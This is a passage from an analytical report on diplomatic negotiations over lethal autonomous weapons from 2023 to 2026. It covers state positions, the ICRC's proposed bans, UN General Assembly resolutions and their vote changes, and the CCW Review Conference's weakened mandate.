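Like Russia, China preferred to address the issue through the CCW, but it did not share Russia's confidence in existing law. It questioned whether autonomous weapons could tell civilians from combatants or judge proportionality on a battlefield. It proposed sorting them into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" systems and considering a ban on the unacceptable ones, modelled on the protocol on blinding lasers. It wanted measures to reduce risks for the rest.

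The United States argued that militaries had for decades used weapons that select and engage targets, such as the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems, "without legal controversy". It considered the term "meaningful human control" unhelpful. In its view, the important thing is that machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and some tasks may suit a computer better than a person.

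The "many States" that supported a two-tier approach, according to the report's summary, did not all mean the same thing by it. The United States used it to restate a distinction in existing law between weapons that are unlawful by nature and weapons that a military may use lawfully with care. Austria, which also supported a two-tier approach, wanted new prohibitions on systems whose effects nobody can adequately explain, predict or control, and on systems that target people in a way that violates human dignity.

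Israel and Austria disagreed most sharply about what the law already requires. Austria held that a weapon with unpredictable effects would violate humanitarian law. Israel countered this line of argument by saying that predictability, reliability and control are not rules of humanitarian law, although they may help a military follow the law. It also argued that nobody can judge a weapon's legality from its capabilities alone, without knowing where and how a military will use it.

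### The Red Cross's proposal

The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) outlines a treaty and gives reasons for each part. It starts from an attacker's existing duties to direct a weapon at a specific military target and to weigh the expected harm to civilians. An attacker can do neither without some control over the weapon's effects. The ICRC concludes that the law requires human control over those effects in each attack, but not direct control over the weapon at every moment.

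It proposes two bans:

- **Unpredictable weapons.** Users must be able to understand and predict what will make the weapon apply force, and to limit its effects. This would rule out, for example, systems that keep learning during an attack and may then strike in circumstances the user did not foresee.
- **Weapons that target people.** The ban would cover any autonomous weapon that a person's presence, proximity or contact triggers, or whose target profile represents people.

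The ICRC supports the second ban partly because a soldier who is a lawful target at launch may surrender or be wounded before the strike, and a weapon that relies on a generalised target profile is unlikely to detect the change. It also argues that killing people through a machine process undermines human dignity and the moral agency of the weapon's user.

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as military vehicles, which excludes a civilian building that troops are using. It would also limit where and for how long a weapon operates and how many times it can strike. As far as feasible, a user should be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. A weapon that does not allow this should have a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.

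A ban on targeting people had much less support than regulation in general. Only 12 of the 58 submissions mentioned the need for one, according to Automated Decision Research.

### The Secretary-General's own conclusions

Guterres gives his own conclusions in paragraphs 88 to 93 of the report. He repeats his call for a treaty by 2026 and writes that international law should ban machines with "the power and discretion to take human lives". The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that lack human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, as he proposed in his 2023 policy brief. He also calls the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a moral line that must not be crossed.

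These three statements do not cover the same weapons. An autonomous weapon that targets soldiers under an operator's supervision would be morally unacceptable by Guterres's standard, but the treaty he proposes might not prohibit it. He does not explain how the statements fit together.

Stop Killer Robots read the report as support for its case, and wrote in *Next steps for treaty on killer robots laid out in UN Secretary-General* (2024) that it "reflects that existing international law is insufficient". This is a fair account of Guterres's view, since he writes of "the need for new prohibitions and regulations", but not of what states told him. Several states wanted to strengthen the law, while others considered it sufficient (para. 67). Several saw no need for a new treaty, and another view was that states should first agree on how existing law applies (para. 72).

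Stop Killer Robots also claimed that the contributions had "categorically demonstrated" that existing law is not enough, but they showed only that governments read the same law differently, as Austria and Israel did on predictability. That is a good argument for clarifying the law, and it is the ICRC's main legal argument for a treaty. But the United States and its partners wanted to clarify the law through their draft articles without committing to a treaty, so the disagreement does not settle what form new rules should take.

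Guterres was also more cautious about changing the forum than some of his supporters. Human Rights Watch urged states to move their discussions out of the CCW and quoted his description of the Assembly as "a venue for inclusive discussions". But he called on the CCW's parties to fulfil the GGE's mandate as soon as possible, and on other states to attend as observers and consider joining the convention. He encouraged the Assembly to keep considering the subject, but did not ask it to open treaty negotiations. He suggested that states could hold informal consultations on the matters in the report, and they did so in New York in 2025.

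## What followed in New York and Geneva, 2023 to 2026

When Guterres released his report in August 2024, the GGE was already working under new instructions. The CCW's parties had agreed in November 2023, between the two votes on Austria's draft, that the group should "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and do so "without prejudging its nature". The group's chair, Ambassador In den Bosch of the Netherlands, later called this a "carefully crafted formula", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

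States with opposite aims could accept the group's mandate, which called for "elements" of an "instrument". Elements are the components of a possible agreement, so the group could draft text but had no authority to negotiate a treaty. The instrument could be a binding protocol or a political declaration. The parties also told the group to take into account the CCW's existing protocols, which are binding, and "other options". The group was to report to the Seventh Review Conference at the end of 2026, where the parties would review the whole convention.

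### Resolution 79/62

On 2 December 2024, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Its preamble went slightly further than that of resolution 78/241. It reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. It also noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls for a binding instrument, which resolution 78/241 had not mentioned, but again omitted his 2026 deadline.

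Much of the operative part dealt with the talks in Geneva. The Assembly called on the GGE to fulfil its mandate "preferably by the end of 2025" and invited the CCW's parties to take the Secretary-General's report into account in the group's work. It encouraged all UN members to take part in the GGE, if only as observers, and to consider joining the convention.

The Assembly added two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to all states, international organisations, the ICRC and civil society. The consultations were to support the GGE's mandate, follow one of its sessions if possible, and start from the Secretary-General's report, including matters that the group had not yet discussed in detail. The Assembly also invited the GGE's chair to brief the meeting.

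Russia was not reassured, and its delegate told the First Committee that the sponsors' real aim was a parallel track "under the pretext of ensuring inclusivity" (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2024). Russia saw no "added value" in the consultations, because the GGE already covered the legal, technical and military questions and was open to states outside the CCW. It voted against every paragraph that set them up.

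### Two days in New York

The consultations began on 12 May 2025. Guterres and Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, spoke on the first day, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). In den Bosch briefed delegates on the GGE and read out its mandate. After an introduction to the Secretary-General's report, delegates discussed the five perspectives the Assembly had named in 2023 (legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical), then the regional and global conferences held outside the CCW.

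Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that 96 states attended the meeting, about half the UN's membership. The figure includes CCW parties, so it does not show how many of the governments attending had no seat in Geneva. Russia's delegate was dismissive, saying in November that the consultations had amounted to a limited number of states repeating well-known positions, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

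In its 2025 resolution, 80/57, the Assembly encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", without deciding where or in what form, but did not order a second round of talks. Stop Killer Robots regretted this, and called it "extremely disappointing" that the resolution did not reflect what it saw as the majority's wish to start negotiating a treaty. The sponsors had made other concessions too. In 2024 the Assembly had noted Guterres's calls to "urgently conclude" treaty negotiations, but in 2025 it noted his calls to "commence" them and added his remark that the CCW's work was "moving in the right direction". It also dropped international criminal law, which it had added in 2024, from its list of the law that applies to these weapons.

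The 2025 resolution was bolder in one respect, because the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". It had never before linked the GGE's drafting to negotiations in this way.

### How the votes changed

The figures are votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Year | Resolution | First Committee | Plenary |
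|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 164-5-8 | 152-4-11 |
| 2024 | 79/62 | 161-3-13 | 166-3-15 |
| 2025 | 80/57 | 156-5-8 | 164-6-7 |

The 2024 committee figures come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), and the 2025 plenary figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Committee support recovered in autumn 2026, when 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

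These totals are fairly steady, but several states changed sides in the plenary.

| State | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | In favour | In favour | Against |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Against | Against |
| Argentina | In favour | In favour | Abstained |
| Poland | In favour | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | Against | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained |
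| Mali | Against | In favour | Neither opposed nor abstained |

Russia and Belarus voted against all three resolutions, and China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained each time. Burundi voted for the 2024 resolution and against the 2025 one.

The most important change was the American reversal. In 2023 the United States had supported the resolution on the condition that nobody weakened the GGE's central role. By 2025 it was one of three states, with Iran and Russia, that requested votes on the draft or on parts of it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Its reasons are best inferred from its statement on another resolution, on military uses of artificial intelligence in general, which it had also supported in 2024 and now opposed. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of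 AI*, Klare (2025) quotes the US delegation's warning that the text could lead towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology, and connects this with President Trump's aim of American dominance in artificial intelligence. The same thinking probably lay behind the vote on autonomous weapons.

India moved the other way, and changes to the text may explain part of this. In 2023 it had objected to parallel mandates and to the mention of regional stability. The Assembly made the 2025 consultations clearly subordinate to the GGE and then did not renew them. In the 2025 draft, the sponsors also replaced the earlier reference to regional stability with concern about "international peace and security". They kept the reference to human rights law, to which India also seems to have objected.

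According to the UN General Assembly's roll-call, eight other states abstained in 2024 but not in 2023: Estonia, Fiji, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. Ukraine and the five nearby countries in this group may have been reluctant to endorse limits on weapons they could need against Russia. Of the eight, only Nicaragua and Poland abstained again in 2025.

### The draft text in Geneva

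From 2024, the Dutch chair of the GGE drew up a "rolling text", a draft of the elements that was revised from session to session. It included the provisional definition of December 2025. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the draft also contained a requirement of "context appropriate human judgment and control" to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with humanitarian law. This wording looks like a compromise, since the United States preferred the term "judgment" and Austria preferred "control".

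Support for negotiating from this draft grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil told the GGE on behalf of 42 countries that the text was unfinished but already a "sufficient basis for negotiations" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By August 2026, more than 70 states had said the same, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). They included 66 CCW parties, about half of the convention's membership and far from a consensus.

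The parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. Delegations skipped the general debate and set the 2026 dates for two five-day sessions of the GGE and for the Review Conference that would follow.

The Secretary-General's 2026 target came up around these talks, but the group never adopted it as its deadline. Several delegates recalled his joint call with the ICRC when In den Bosch briefed them in New York in autumn 2025, alongside the First Committee's meetings, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. In March 2026 the chair said the target would realistically be missed. He noted that it lay outside the GGE's remit and that states found it hard to agree even on non-binding elements.

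At the March session, Belgium warned against a "consensus spree" in which delegations deleted paragraph after paragraph to reach agreement, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks. Belgium wanted the group to produce something with an effect in the real world.

The GGE's chair later told the committee preparing the Review Conference that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (UN Transcripts, 2026). The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 states had reached consensus and called it an important step towards regulation (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Supporters of a treaty were more critical. *Russia and the United States block legal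 rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) calls the report "heavily watered-down" and blames both countries for weakening it.

Both descriptions can be right. States that had argued over definitions for years now had a common text. But consensus means only that no party objected, and states may have stopped objecting because the contentious parts were gone.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for a conference scheduled to last five days. Julien Thöni, a Swiss ambassador, chaired it. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference ended in the early hours of Saturday, 21 November, after a night of closed negotiations.

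Most delegations wanted a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen supported a one-year deadline. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's midweek count, and the press also reported nearly 100 states. Løvold, who sympathizes with the treaty's supporters and whose newsletter covers arms treaties, followed the changes to the proposal most closely.

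| Stage | What the parties would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The main parts in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts |
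| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

In diplomatic drafting, square brackets mark words that states have not agreed on. The "framework protocol" puzzled delegates because the CCW is itself a framework to which the parties add protocols.

The last two changes came from Russia. By 2:00 the treaty's supporters had given up the requirement that the result be binding, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Some suspected this was a tactic.

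The final mandate is weaker than the majority wanted, but in 2023 the parties had asked the GGE for elements of an instrument, and they have now agreed to draft the instrument itself. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported Thöni's statement that the drafting would take place over the next two years, and an Associated Press report in Arab News (2026) gives 2028 as the date. The parties did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. They could still make it a protocol, but any one of them can block that.

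Governments and campaigners judged the result differently. The Swiss foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Switzerland had chaired the conference, so it had reason to present it as a success. Human Rights Watch called the result disappointing. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of artificial intelligence, called it an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said that delay put civilians at risk because militaries were already using the technology.

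Russia and the United States both opposed the stronger mandate. According to news reports, the United States was among the states that resisted a specific mandate for binding negotiations. Løvold holds it partly responsible for weakening the text during the week, but in his account only Russia was still holding out in the final hours. Russia's position was consistent with what it had said since 2023, and the American position with the country's turn against international regulation in 2025.

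### Did the Assembly weaken the Geneva talks?

Little of what followed supports the predictions Russia and China made in 2023. Russia had said the resolution would undermine the GGE and divide states, and China had said new discussions in the Assembly would harm the process in Geneva. The GGE kept its mandate, met as planned and adopted its report by consensus. The Assembly created no rival negotiating body and repeatedly urged states to work through the GGE. The Assembly's consultations took two days, while the parties gave the GGE up to 30 days of meetings between 2024 and 2026.

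Russia was right that a discussion would start in New York and that some supporters hoped it would lead further. In 2023 Stop Killer Robots welcomed the new agenda item as "a further platform" for action within the UN. But a second discussion would do harm only if it drew effort away from the first or hardened positions there, and events do not suggest that it did either. The states that pressed hardest for a treaty argued for it in the GGE. Brazil, which spoke for the 42 countries in Geneva, also co-sponsored the 2025 resolution in New York.

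The votes also cast doubt on whether the choice of forum was the main problem. The 2025 resolution ordered no new consultations and directed the work back to the CCW, which should have eased fears of a parallel process. Yet six states opposed it, more than had opposed either earlier resolution. A year later Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the CCW, the forum it had called the only suitable one. Its concern for the GGE may have been sincere, but it opposed new rules in both forums.

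### Did it give them impetus?

Austria had hoped that a resolution would give the Geneva talks new momentum, and the timing suggests that its effort may have helped. The CCW's parties agreed on a more ambitious mandate within weeks of the First Committee's vote. The Assembly had not yet adopted the resolution, so only the draft and the committee's vote could have influenced them. The 164 votes in favour may have made it awkward for the parties to agree on nothing, but they might well have agreed on a similar mandate without Austria's draft. The GGE had already reached some common conclusions in May 2023, and the United States and its partners had proposed draft articles that March.

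The growth in support for negotiations is equally hard to attribute. Between September 2025 and August 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate on the rolling text rose from 42 to more than 70. The New York consultations took place four months before Brazil's statement and may have helped some governments form a position. But the text these states endorsed was drafted in Geneva, and it gave them something specific to support. The later count of 98 concerned a binding instrument in general, so it is not comparable with the earlier figures.

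The Assembly's specific requests had poor results. It asked the GGE to finish preferably by the end of 2025, but the group finished in September 2026, just in time for the Review Conference. The Assembly also called for work "with a view to future negotiations", but the parties still removed the word "negotiations". The human control provision in the rolling text cannot be clearly traced to the Secretary-General's report, because states had already been using similar language in Geneva and in their joint statement of 2022.

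The Assembly's clearest contribution was to let states outside the CCW put their views on record and to show, year after year, how few governments opposed discussing the subject. This may have added to the pressure on the opponents, but it could not remove their veto. Løvold concludes from the events of November 2026 that states that want rules "will now have to pursue them elsewhere". If they do so at the United Nations, the subject will have left Geneva, as Russia predicted, but mainly because Russia's own objections kept negotiations from starting there.
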